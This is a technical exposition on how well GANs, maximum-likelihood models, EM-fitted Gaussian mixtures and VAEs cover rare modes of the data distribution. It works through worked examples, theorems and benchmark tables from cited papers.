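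To analyze packing, they needed a definition of collapse that does not depend on what counts as a mode. P and G exhibit **(ε, δ)-mode collapse**, for 0 ≤ ε < δ ≤ 1, if there is a set S with

P(S) ≥ δ and G(S) ≤ ε

PacGAN defines mode collapse as the existence of a set that holds at least a share δ of the data but at most a share ε of the generator's output. The coverage constant ψ is the smallest ratio ε/δ over all such collapses for a given pair of distributions, or 1 if there are none. PacGAN's definition is more detailed than ψ because it records how much data is affected as well as how badly.

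Their example takes P uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and compares two generators. The first is uniform from 0.2 to 1 and never produces the lowest fifth of the data. The second has density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both have a total variation of 0.2 from P, but ψ is 0 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With packing, the discriminator compares P^m with G^m, the distributions of groups of m independent samples, and the tie breaks:

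| Samples per group (m) | Total variation, generator missing a fifth of the data | Total variation, lopsided generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.339 |

The first column of distances is 1 − 0.8^m, the chance that a group of m real samples includes at least one from the missing fifth. Lin and colleagues prove that no pair with the same starting distance can have a distance that grows faster with m. More generally, pairs with strong mode collapse have distances near the top of the possible range, while those without it are near the bottom. A generator that minimizes the packed distance is therefore penalized more for missing part of the data than for being slightly unbalanced.

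The analysis assumes an ideal discriminator, unlimited data and a loss equal to total variation. Packing also gives only a modest gain for a rare mode, because 1 − (1 − w)^m is close to m·w when w is small. Packing four images raises the penalty for missing the "1"s from 0.0017 to 0.0066. The penalty becomes large only when a group has a good chance of containing the rare mode, which here requires several hundred images per group.

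### Mode counts on Stacked MNIST

The standard benchmark for mode dropping stacks three random handwritten digits from MNIST as the red, green and blue channels of one image. This gives 1,000 roughly equally common digit combinations. A separately trained classifier reads the digits in each generated image, and a combination counts as covered if it appears at least once. Papers usually also report the reverse KL divergence between the generator's frequencies for the 1,000 combinations and the uniform distribution.

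The early results depended heavily on the sizes of the two networks. The table gives the average number of combinations found. Lin and colleagues took the figures for unrolling from Metz and colleagues and ran the rest themselves. They report training five times as long as Metz and colleagues did, so part of packing's lead may come from longer training.

| Discriminator size | Plain GAN | Unrolled, 10 steps | Packed, m = 2 | Packed, m = 4 |
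|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the generator | 78.5 | 327.2 | 484.5 | 667.4 |
| Half of the generator | 487.7 | 817.4 | 840.7 | 820.2 |

Doubling the discriminator's relative size helped the plain GAN more than ten unrolling steps did at the smaller size. In a test with a different architecture, 128,000 training images and 26,000 generated images, a plain GAN found 78.9 combinations on average. Packing two samples raised this to all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary GANs can also find all 1,000 if the discriminator is large enough.

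*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which combines the paired loss with two penalties on the discriminator's slope. R1 is the average squared slope at real images, and R2 is the same at fakes. When the generator is perfect, the discriminator should be flat, because any slope would push the generator away from the solution. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the paired loss alone does not always converge, and that adding either penalty makes it converge if training starts close enough to the solution.

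In practice one penalty was not enough. With small networks on Stacked MNIST:

- With R1 alone, both the standard and the paired loss diverged early.
- With R1 and R2, the standard loss trained stably but found only 693 combinations, with a reverse KL of 0.927.
- With R1 and R2, the paired loss found all 1,000, with a reverse KL of 0.078.

The middle result shows that a GAN can train stably and still lose almost a third of the modes. Unstable training and mode loss are therefore separate problems, though papers often treat them as one.

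Huang and colleagues then compared a larger R3GAN with published scores:

| Model | Combinations found | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a slope penalty | 959 | 0.73 |
| StyleGAN2, long a standard image GAN | 940 | 0.42 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 |
| DDGAN, a hybrid of GAN and diffusion model | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 |

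The rows come from different papers and setups. PacGAN's own paper reports 1,000 combinations and a reverse KL of 0.06, better than the entry here.

The benchmark also leaves little room to measure further improvement. With 26,000 generated images, even a perfect generator would score a reverse KL of about 0.02 because of sampling noise. A generator can produce every combination and still cover some of them poorly. A combination generated at a tenth of its proper rate would still appear in about 93% of tests of this size. Because the combinations are about equally common, the test does not show what happens to rare modes when others are common. It also does not measure variety within a combination.

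Huang and colleagues report estimates of R3GAN's extreme recall on natural images. It reached 0.57 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL, a much larger GAN. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels it reached 0.59, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 for many diffusion models. They did not test higher-resolution ImageNet or large text-to-image models. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) later used the design to generate embryo images, citing its stability.

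### Mass near every region of the data

Mode counts are evidence about particular models, but *CyclOT* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general statement about what a low discriminator-based loss implies. The method learns one map from a source distribution to the data and another back, and trains discriminators at both ends. The source plays the role of the noise in an ordinary GAN.

Their loss includes the neural JS, which is the JS formula with the best discriminator from a limited family in place of the ideal one. For a set A, let A^(r) be the set of all points within distance r of A. For any distance r > 0 and any slack s between 0 and 1, there are a discriminator size M and a threshold β such that, if the family is at least that large and the neural JS is at most β, then

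G(A^(r)) ≥ P(A) − s for every set A

If A holds 1% of the data and s is 0.005, the generator puts at least 0.5% of its output within r of A.

1. Xu and colleagues consider a sequence of growing discriminator families that together can approximate any continuous function with values between 0 and 1. They show that for a large enough family, a small enough neural JS forces the Wasserstein distance below any chosen level. Suppose this failed. Then there would be generators that stay a fixed distance from P while their neural JS shrinks to zero under ever larger families. Because the data space is closed and bounded, some of these generators would converge to a limit. No discriminator in any of the families could tell the limit from P, so it would equal P, which contradicts the fixed distance.
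2. They choose the level r·√s for W₂, the version of Wasserstein distance that takes the square root of the average squared distance moved.
3. In the best transport plan, the share of probability that moves a distance of r or more is at most W₂²/r², which is less than s. All the rest of the probability in A comes from within r of A, so G must put at least P(A) − s there.

This does not conflict with the finite-discriminator theorem, because Arora and colleagues fix the discriminator's size and find a generator it cannot detect, while Xu and colleagues let the discriminator grow until it is large enough for the desired precision.

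The guarantee does not ensure pointwise coverage, for two reasons. First, it lets the generator place probability near a region instead of in it. A generator that reproduces a large but finite set of training images can satisfy the guarantee, since those images may come within r of nearly all the data, but its ψ is still 0. Second, the slack s is subtracted, so the inequality guarantees nothing for a set whose share of the data is below s. To protect the "1"s among the clothes, s must be below 0.0017 and r must be small enough that no picture of clothing counts as near a "1".

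There is also no way to check the conditions for a particular network, because the argument by contradiction shows that M and β exist but gives no formula for them, and both depend on the unknown P. The result assumes exact averages over the distributions and the best discriminator in the family. Xu and colleagues do not prove that training reaches a low enough loss.

Their experiments are consistent with good coverage of common modes. They trained maps from images of the digits 0–4 to images of 5–9. A classifier placed 95.7% of CyclOT's outputs among the digits 5–9, and the class proportions within that group had a total variation of 0.039 from the real ones. For the four other learned maps they tested, the total variation was between 0.130 and 0.241. Each of the five target digits makes up roughly a fifth of the data, so the experiments did not test coverage of rare modes.

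### What a perfectly trained GAN guarantees

The original analysis gives the strongest possible guarantee, G = P and ψ = 1, if data are unlimited, the discriminator can be any function, the generator family contains P, and training reaches the global minimum. Relaxing each assumption weakens the guarantee in a different way.

With a finite training set and an unrestricted discriminator, the global minimum is a copy of the training set, which has a ψ of 0 for a continuous P. If the generator family does not contain P, the best generator under JS may miss a rare mode, as the single Gaussian did with the three-mode data. In practice the family often does not contain P, because a continuous network fed Gaussian noise cannot produce modes with completely empty space between them. A limited discriminator guarantees only a small neural net distance, and alternating updates may not reach the minimum.

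Getting close to the minimum loss doesn't guarantee that a generator covers rare modes. Dropping the "1" mode alone gives a JS divergence of about 0.0006, so JS would have to be below that to rule out a generator that never draws a "1". A trained discriminator cannot confirm this, because the best discriminator in a limited family always gives a value at or below the true JS. The estimate can therefore be below 0.0006 when the true divergence is not.

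## Maximum likelihood: when it keeps a rare mode and when it gives it up

Real images reach a GAN's generator only through the discriminator. Maximum likelihood has no discriminator and scores the generator on the training examples themselves, so an example from a rare mode enters the loss directly. Given examples x₁, …, xₙ, the quantity it maximizes over the generator family is

L(G) = (1/n) Σ log g(xᵢ)

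### From log-probability to forward KL

As n grows, L(G) approaches E_P[log g(x)], the average over the data distribution. Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits this into two terms:

E_P[log g(x)] = E_P[log p(x)] − E_P[log (p(x)/g(x))] = E_P[log p(x)] − KL(P||G)

The generator does not affect E_P[log p(x)], so the G that maximizes the left side also minimizes forward KL.

Because log g(x) falls without limit as g(x) approaches 0, a generator that gives even one training example zero probability has an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the mass-covering or zero-avoiding property, and says it leads to the broad support that lets a language model produce valid sequences that were not in its training text.

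A small change to the generator shows how strong the push is. Moving a tiny amount δ of probability from outcome A to outcome C changes the average log-probability by

δ · (p(C)/g(C) − p(A)/g(A))

In the three-outcome example, p/g is 100 at C and 0.98 at A, so moving a small probability δ from A to C raises the expected log-likelihood by about 99δ. The gain is largest when the probability goes to the outcome with the worst coverage. If the generator can move probability freely, such moves keep raising the likelihood until p/g is the same everywhere, which happens only when G = P.

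Two things weaken the push to add probability to C. The logarithm falls slowly, so producing a 1% mode a thousand times too rarely lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.059 nats. The model family may also contain no generator that adds probability to C without fitting the rest of the data worse.

### Two generators and a threshold

The published example by Zhong and colleagues in which forward KL prefers a generator without the side modes, mentioned earlier, shows the second problem with the smallest possible family. The data are

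P = 0.98·N(0, 1) + 0.01·N(10, 1) + 0.01·N(−10, 1)

and the family contains two generators. G1 is N(0, 1). G2 has the same three modes as P, with weights 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Maximum likelihood selects G1, at 1.28 bits against 1.40, and loses both side modes.

On an item from the central mode, G2's log-density is lower than G1's by −ln 0.34, or 1.08 nats. On an item from a side mode, G1's is lower by an average of 10²/2 + ln 0.33, or 48.9 nats. Central items make up 98% of the data and side items 2%, so averaged over all the data, G2 loses 1.06 nats on central items and gains 0.98 on side items, which leaves G1 with a slightly higher average log-likelihood.

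These totals are close, and a small change in the data reverses the choice. If the side modes lie at distance d from the center and together hold a share s of the data, G2 wins when

s · (d²/2 + ln 0.33) > (1 − s) · 1.08

With the side modes at distance 10, the choice flips once s exceeds about 2.2%. With s fixed at 2%, it flips once the distance exceeds about 10.4.

| Share of the side modes | Distance | Forward KL of G1 (bits) | Forward KL of G2 (bits) | Selected |
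|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.63 | 1.47 | G1 |
| 2% | 10 | 1.28 | 1.40 | G1 |
| 2% | 11 | 1.58 | 1.40 | G2 |
| 2.5% | 10 | 1.61 | 1.36 | G2 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.64 | 0.99 | G2 |

Training the same two generators with the same objective therefore covers all three modes in one setting but only one in the next.

G2 has a coverage constant ψ of about 0.35. Zhong and colleagues put ψ for G1 at about 10⁻⁷, but they get this from a ratio of masses, as G1 sends two samples in a billion to a region that holds 2% of the data. Their condition must hold at every point, and at x = 10 the ratio g/p is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. This ratio falls toward 0 farther out, so ψ for G1 over the whole line is 0.

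A third generator escapes the large penalty with only a small change. It mixes 99.9% of N(0, 1) with 0.1% of a very wide bell curve, N(0, 100), which lowers forward KL from 1.28 bits to 0.11, far below G2's. Yet it sends only about 0.04% of its samples to the regions that hold 2% of the data, and those samples are spread thinly instead of clustered around ±10. Its ψ is 0.006.

### Families that allow mixtures

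Zhong and colleagues defend their two-member family by correctly pointing out that every practical generator has limited expressive power. But their example also depends on the family leaving out mixtures of its members. Drawing from G1 with probability 32/33 and from G2 with probability 1/33 reproduces P exactly. If the family contained all such mixtures, maximum likelihood would choose this one and ψ would be 1.

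Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that such families, which mathematicians call convex, give maximum likelihood a better coverage guarantee in general. A short argument gives a version of the result. Let Ĝ be the maximum-likelihood generator and G any other member. Shifting Ĝ slightly toward G cannot raise the average log-probability, and working out the derivative gives

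E_P[g(x)/ĝ(x)] ≤ 1

If some member G has coverage constant ψ₀, then g(x) ≥ ψ₀·p(x), and so E_P[p(x)/ĝ(x)] ≤ 1/ψ₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every set S then satisfies

Ĝ(S) ≥ ψ₀ · P(S)²

When some member of the family has ψ₀ = ½, a 1% mode keeps at least 1/200 of its true share. This guarantee is weak, but far stronger than the one from a bound on forward KL alone, which ensures only an exponentially small share. Mixtures with fixed components and adjustable weights form a convex family, but neural networks of a fixed size usually don't. Mixing the distributions of two such networks generally gives a distribution that no single network of that size can represent.

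### One Gaussian stretched over three modes

A generator can also cover by stretching. Suppose the family contains every single Gaussian, with any mean and variance, and the data are the earlier three-mode mixture with weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 at 0, 10 and −10. The average log-density of a Gaussian with mean m and variance v is

−½ ln(2πv) − E_P[(x − m)²]/(2v)

and it is highest when m and v equal the mean and variance of the data. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, so the fit is N(0, 11).

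Its forward KL is 0.80 nats, compared with 4.6 for N(0, 1), and its ψ is about 0.04, reached at x = ±11. It misses no mode, but about 30% of its samples fall at distances between 3 and 6 from the center, compared with about 0.2% of the data.

The stretching protects a mode only if the mode is fairly common. For side modes with total share s at distance d, the worst ratio of g to p is

ψ ≈ e^(−1/(2s)) / ((s/2) · √(1 + s·d²))

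The exponent depends on the share s, not on the distance. It is −5 when s = 10% and −25 when s = 2%. With the 2% share, ψ at distance 10 falls to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The fitted curve is then N(0, 3), which puts about 0.05% of its samples where 2% of the data lie.

The same tradeoff is milder in more flexible models. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into data and can compute g(x) exactly. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) fitted one to data with separate modes. The flow covered every mode but joined them with a thin filament of density, because it too is a continuous map of Gaussian noise.

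### Fitting that stops in the wrong place

Everything so far assumes that training finds the best generator in the family. For mixtures of Gaussians, the standard fitting method is expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates two steps:

1. For every data point, compute the probability that each component of the current model produced it.
2. Move each component's center to the average of the data, weighted by those probabilities.

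Expectation-maximization (EM) never lowers the likelihood from one iteration to the next, but it can stop at a local maximum. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) settled an open question in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* by showing that, with three or more modes, the likelihood at a local maximum can be arbitrarily far below the global maximum. This can happen even in the most favorable case, with equal weights, known variances, well-separated modes and unlimited data.

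Their construction puts two true centers close together and a third far away, for example at 0, 10 and 100. If the fitted centers are 5, 100 and 100, EM does not move them. The component at 5 is the nearest to every point around 0 and 10, and those points average 5, while the other two components share the points around 100. Forward KL is 8.1 nats, although the model family contains a perfect fit. Two-thirds of the data lie within 3 units of 0 or 10, but only about 1.5% of the generator's output does.

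Bad starts are common too. People usually draw the starting centers from the data. In this example, at least two of the three centers land around 100 in 7 cases out of 27, and EM then ends in the trap. For M modes, Jin and colleagues construct mixtures on which a random start fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), for a fixed constant c. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends the usual remedy of running EM several times and keeping the result with the highest likelihood, but on Jin and colleagues' mixtures the number of runs needed grows exponentially with M.

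*Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) proves that the bad solutions all have a similar structure: one component covers several true modes, several components crowd onto the same mode, or a component fits almost nothing. *On Model-Based Clustering With Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that replacing the likelihood with a loss related to Wasserstein distance rules out solutions in which many components crowd onto few modes, if the true modes form sufficiently separated groups.

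Another way out is to use more components than the data have modes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that a gradient version of EM then recovers the true mixture from a random start with high probability, if the modes are far enough apart and the number of components is at least of order

(1/w) · log(m/w)

where m is the number of true modes and w is the weight of the rarest. The superfluous components lose their weight during training. What matters is that at least one component starts in each mode, and a mode of weight w gets none of n random starts with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. For the "1"s among the clothes, a 95% chance of at least one start takes about 1,800 components. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) notes a cost of the extra components, which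 is that standard gradient methods slow down near the solution, and designs methods that do not.

### Likelihood without a ceiling

The link between likelihood and forward KL fails when the data have no density. This is a realistic worry for images because, under the manifold hypothesis, natural images fill only a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) in the space of all possible pixel values. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) works out the consequences.

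In their simplest example the data take the value −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a pair of bell curves with adjustable centers, weights and a shared width σ. With the centers at −1 and 1 and weights λ and 1 − λ, the average log-density for small σ is

0.3 ln λ + 0.7 ln(1 − λ) − ln σ − ½ ln 2π

As σ shrinks, the log-likelihood grows without limit, whatever λ is. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lower it by 0.58 nats compared with the correct weights, but halving σ raises it by 0.69. A model can therefore keep raising its likelihood while producing the wrong proportions. At any fixed σ, the correct weights still give the highest likelihood, but a high likelihood doesn't show whether training has found them.

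Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove the general result that, for any smooth distribution on the surface, whether or not it matches the data, some sequence of generators approaches it while their density grows to infinity at every point of the surface. Forward KL is infinite for all of these generators, so it can't be used to rank them. The researchers call this effect manifold overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it can persist with unlimited data, and comparing likelihoods on training and test examples does not reveal it, because new examples lie on the same surface and score just as well.

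High dimension makes the imbalance worse. If images with 3,072 color values lay on a 20-dimensional surface, halving the model's width around that surface would raise the average log-likelihood by 3,052 × ln 2, or about 2,100 nats. Producing a 1% mode a million times too rarely would lower it by about 0.13 nats, which narrowing the width by 0.004% would offset.

In their experiments, a VAE trained on a lower bound of the likelihood showed this effect. It gave the value 1 a probability of about 0.53 instead of 0.7, even after they rounded its outputs to −1 or 1. To fix this, they compressed the data to a few dimensions, then applied maximum likelihood to the compressed version. With a normalizing flow as the second step, this cut a VAE's FID from 188.9 to 73.0 on Fashion-MNIST and from 270.3 to 175.1 on CIFAR-10. FID does not separate mode weights from image quality, so the improvement is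 only indirect evidence about coverage.

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey, extends the diagnosis to VAEs, flows, energy-based models and autoregressive models of continuous data. *From Core to Detail* (2026) points out that a finite training set is itself a surface of dimension zero, so a flow could also reach unlimited likelihood by memorizing it. Adding noise to the data is an older remedy, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues had tested and found insufficient. On Fashion-MNIST it cut the FID of an autoregressive model from 72.7 to 23.1, but the FID of a larger VAE rose slightly, from 179.1 to 183.4. *From Core to Detail* trains its flow on images with fresh Gaussian noise added at every step. This limits the likelihood, and the best model is then a slightly blurred copy of the training set. The noise also hides any variation smaller than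 itself. Language models do not need added noise, because the probability of a token cannot exceed 1.

### What a nearly perfect fit leaves open

Maximum likelihood gives G = P and ψ = 1 if the family contains P, the data are unlimited and have a density, and training finds the global maximum. Rich families nearly meet the first condition. *Characterisations of Kullback--Leibler approximation by finite Gaussian mixtures* (2026) shows that Gaussian mixtures with enough components can bring forward KL as close to zero as desired only if the data have finite variance. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that supplies the training examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that training a Gaussian mixture with adjustable weights on only some of the modes removes the others entirely at the optimum.

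Real training stops at a small positive KL, and because KL is an average, pointwise coverage can still fail. Let P be N(0, 1). The generators N(0, 1.01) and N(0, 0.99) both have a forward KL of about 0.000025 nats, but ψ is 0.995 for the first and 0 for the second, whose density falls faster than the data's in the tails. The second generator's shortfall reaches a factor of two only about 12 standard deviations out, which is too far to matter in practice.

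How much of the data a small average can conceal matters more in practice. Chen and colleagues define a coverage profile, the share of the data on which p/g is at least N. It becomes zero once N exceeds 1/ψ. They prove that

share with p/g ≥ N ≤ KL(P||G) / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

With a KL of 0.1 nats, up to 2.8% of the data can be a hundred times too rare in the model's output, and up to 0.8% a million times too rare. The bound is nearly exact, since a model that gives probability q/N to an outcome of probability q almost reaches it. This agrees with the earlier bound on the mass of a set.

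Chen and colleagues then watched the coverage of a transformer, the standard network for language models, shrink while its loss improved. Each prompt described a graph, and the model had to output a path through it. In 90% of the training graphs the correct path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. Each prompt contained the information about which rule applied, but it was too hard for the model to extract.

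A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart minimizes its loss by giving the majority path a probability of 0.9 and the minority path 0.1, for an average loss of 0.33 nats. An even split gives the correct path a probability of at least one-half on every graph, but has an average loss of 0.69 nats. Consistent with this, coverage was best partway through training, when the model handled both kinds about equally well. After that, the loss kept falling while coverage of the rarer kind got worse.

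Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing among saved versions of a model with a tournament that compares their coverage instead of their average loss. On the graph task, the tournament winner was more likely to produce a correct path within a fixed number of attempts than the version with the lowest KL divergence.

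## Variational autoencoders: where coverage is gained and lost

Maximum likelihood requires g(x) at every training example, but a VAE has no practical way to compute it. Training therefore raises a lower bound on log g(x), and the gap between the bound and log g(x) can change which modes the trained model produces.

### The evidence lower bound

A VAE has three parts.

- The prior is a fixed distribution over short vectors called codes, usually a standard Gaussian. Write prior(z) for its density at code z.
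- The decoder is a network that turns a code into a distribution over outputs, dec(x|z). For images this is usually a Gaussian centered on the network's output f(z), with standard deviation c in every pixel.
- The encoder is a second network, needed only in training, that turns an example x into a distribution over codes, enc(z|x). This is usually Gaussian too.

To generate, the model draws z from the prior and then x from the decoder, so

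g(x) = ∫ prior(z) · dec(x|z) dz

The integral runs over all codes, which is why nobody computes it directly. Bayes' rule gives the true posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced x:

post(z|x) = prior(z) · dec(x|z) / g(x)

Solving for g(x) and taking logarithms gives, for any code z,

log g(x) = log prior(z) + log dec(x|z) − log post(z|x)

The left side doesn't depend on z, so it stays the same when we average the right side over codes drawn from the encoder. Adding and subtracting log enc(z|x) inside that average gives

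log g(x) = E_enc[log dec(x|z)] − KL(enc||prior) + KL(enc||post)

The first two terms are the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The first rewards accurate reconstruction of x from its code, and the second keeps the codes close to the prior. The last term is the encoder's error. It is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log g(x). Averaged over the data,

E_P[ELBO] = E_P[log p(x)] − KL(P||G) − E_P[KL(enc||post)]

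Training a VAE thus minimizes forward KL plus the average encoder error. This is maximum likelihood when the encoder matches the posterior exactly. Zhong and colleagues derive the same identity and conclude that a VAE, like maximum likelihood in general, does not guarantee any coverage constant.

Many practitioners multiply KL(enc||prior) by a weight β. With a Gaussian decoder, this amounts to changing the decoder noise c. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) analyzes an objective in which β and c appear only as the product β·c², so training with weight β and noise c gives the same networks as training with weight 1 and noise c√β. Below, β is 1 unless stated otherwise.

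### The price of missing a mode

Up to a constant, the reconstruction term for an image x is −‖x − f(z)‖²/(2c²). Suppose the closest picture of clothing differs from a handwritten "1" by a total squared difference of 50, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If c is 0.1, the loss on each "1" that the decoder can't reproduce rises by 2,500 nats. Although "1"s make up only 0.17% of the clothing mixture, this raises the average loss by about 4 nats. The same omission would raise the loss of a GAN with an ideal discriminator by about 0.0006. If c is 1, the VAE's loss rises by 25 nats for each missed "1", or 0.04 on average.

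VAEs tend to reach every mode because of the reconstruction term, whose weight is set by the decoder noise. The noise also spreads some probability around each reconstruction. But the reconstruction term only ensures that some codes decode to a given kind of image. A mode's share of the output is roughly the prior probability of those codes, which the reconstruction term doesn't control.

### Comparisons with GANs on ImageNet

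*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) and *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) both compare generators on ImageNet. Neither includes a plain VAE, but several of the models they compare generate codes that the decoder of a VAE, or of a close relative, turns into images. Recall here is the estimated share of real images that lie close to some generated image. Coverage is the share of real images whose neighborhood contains at least one generated image.

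| Model | Recall, *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* | Coverage, same source | Recall, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (second source: BigGAN-deep) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Latent diffusion, on codes | 0.76 | 0.93 | – |
| DiT-XL/2, diffusion on codes | – | – | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2, a related model on codes | – | – | 0.59 |
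| Drifting Model, one-step, on codes | – | – | 0.62 |
| Drifting Model, one-step, on pixels | – | – | 0.56–0.58 |

The two values for StyleGAN-XL show that scores from the two sources are not comparable. Within each source, the models that work on codes score far higher than BigGAN. Their lead over StyleGAN-XL is small, and latent diffusion has lower coverage than StyleGAN-XL. The last pair of rows best isolates the effect of the autoencoder. One method scores slightly higher there on codes than on pixels, so compressing images into codes did not reduce its measured recall. Like the extreme recall scores mentioned earlier, these scores give little information about whether a rare mode gets its proper share.

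### Decoder noise: too much or too little

Too much decoder noise blurs. Two equally common modes, each a bell curve of width c, merge into a single peak when their centers are less than 2c apart. Even a little blur can ruin the coverage constant in high dimension. Take a mode that is a round Gaussian with standard deviation s in each of 3,072 color values, and a decoder that reproduces it perfectly but adds independent noise of s/10. At the center of the mode, g/p is

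(1.01)^(−1536) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

The mode still gets its full share of the samples, and a person might not notice the noise. But ψ compares densities point by point, and the noise has moved almost all the probability slightly outward.

Too little noise leads to the manifold overfitting described in the previous section. *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (Dai and Wipf, 2019) showed that when images lie on a low-dimensional surface, the learned noise of a Gaussian VAE goes to zero at the optimum, and that the model can then reproduce the surface but get the distribution on it wrong.

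In *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021) studied whether training finds the surface on which the data lie. Gradient descent recovered that surface with linear networks, but with nonlinear networks it often found a higher-dimensional surface containing the true one. Such a model may reach every mode, but it also generates samples unlike any data.

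### An encoder too simple for the posterior

The ELBO ranks decoders by log-likelihood minus encoder error, so a decoder with lower likelihood can score higher if the encoder can match its posteriors more closely. If two distant regions of code space decode equally well to the same image, the true posterior has two peaks, and a Gaussian encoder that covers only one has an error of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Nearly losing a mode that holds 1% of the data can lower the average log-likelihood by as little as 0.059 nats, so a small reduction in encoder error can outweigh it.

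Kalinin calculates how large the effect can be in a model simple enough to solve. Each class of data is a single image, the encoder gives each class one Gaussian in code space, and the decoder can be any function. The best decoder then outputs an average of the class images, weighted by the probability that the code came from each class.

With two equally common classes, the result is mild, and both survive with nearly half of the output each. The two Gaussians always overlap somewhat, and codes in the overlap decode to blends. Kalinin's formulas imply that if the images are 28c apart, about 7% of prior draws decode to a blend in which neither image has more than 90% of the weight, and at 89c about 5% still do.

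Coverage is much worse when classes are unequal in size. At a distance of 89c, Kalinin finds that a class with 5% of the data receives only 0.2% of the prior, so the model generates it about 25 times less often than it should. This happens at the optimum of the training objective, with unlimited data and a perfect decoder.

Maximum likelihood would do better here. Its decoder would switch from one image to the other at a point with 5% of the prior beyond it. But the true posterior for the rare class would then be just the tail of a Gaussian, cut off sharply at that point, which a Gaussian encoder can't match. To reduce the mismatch, the best VAE gives the rare class a narrow Gaussian far out in the tail of the prior. In the limit of zero decoder noise, the formulas give a boundary about 4.1 standard deviations from the prior's mean, with less than 0.002% of the prior beyond it.

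### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for every input, so the codes carry no information about the input. A simple Gaussian decoder then outputs the average of the data for every code, and the model generates samples from a single round Gaussian. If the decoder is itself a strong generative model, such as a language model, collapse need not harm coverage, because the decoder can fit P without the codes.

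In Kalinin's model, two equally common classes collapse into one when their distance D is below 2c√β. At β = 1 the collapse loses little, since two bell curves that close together have a single peak anyway. At β = 4 the model merges classes up to 4c apart, which are easy to distinguish.

Rare classes are more vulnerable, and the outcome depends on where training starts. For a class with 1% of the data, the separated solution has the lower loss once D exceeds about 3.9c. But the merged solution remains a local minimum until

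D = c / √(w(1 − w))

which is about 10c for w = 1%. Between 3.9c and 10c, gradient descent that begins near the merged solution can stay there. At 9c, the merged model would put about 5 samples in a million closer to the rare image than to the common one, when the data would put 10,000 there.

The merged solution stops being a local minimum once the "1"s are about 25c from the clothing. With the squared difference of 50 assumed earlier, they are 71c away if c is 0.1, and the VAE would learn to separate them. If c is 1, they are only 7c away, and training could miss them permanently. These thresholds are only a rough guide because real classes vary internally. Zhong and colleagues saw a VAE miss the smaller of two modes whose sizes differed by a factor of 400.

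Kalinin also trained a real VAE on images of the digits 0 and 1. As predicted, stronger regularization brought the centers of the two classes together until they almost coincided. But the measured transition between them narrowed, while the theory predicts that it should widen. Kalinin attributes the difference to a measurement that used the centers of the encoder's Gaussians but not their widths. The experiment therefore supports the account of collapse only qualitatively.

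### Mismatch between the prior and the codes

Running the encoder over all the data gives a distribution of codes,

agg(z) = E_P[enc(z|x)]

Training fits the decoder to codes from agg, but generation draws codes from the prior. The KL term of the ELBO, averaged over the data, is the sum of KL(agg||prior) and the information that codes carry about their examples. This term therefore pulls agg toward the prior, but the reconstruction term pulls it away. Kalinin shows that, in an ideally trained VAE, the codes have the same mean and variance as the prior in every coordinate. They can still form separate clusters with almost nothing between them.

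A prior hole is a region where the prior has substantial probability and agg has almost none. Codes from a hole decode to blends or to images unlike the data, which lowers sample quality. The opposite mismatch, where agg exceeds the prior, is the one that harms coverage. Suppose that at every code

prior(z) ≥ ψ · agg(z)

Multiplying both sides by dec(x|z) and integrating over z gives

g(x) ≥ ψ · rec(x)

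where rec is the distribution of the model's own reconstructions. A guarantee in code space therefore carries over to images, to the extent that the reconstructions match the data. Kalinin's rare class breaks the condition, because agg puts 5% of its probability in a region that has 0.2% of the prior.

*From Points to Spheres* (2025) measures holes by encoding 1,000 examples and setting a distance threshold from the typical spacing between neighboring codes. It then draws 1,000 codes from the prior and reports the share that land within the threshold of an encoded example. A low score indicates holes, but a high score does not show that rare modes are covered, because a mode whose codes sit in the far tail of the prior receives hardly any draws and barely affects the score.

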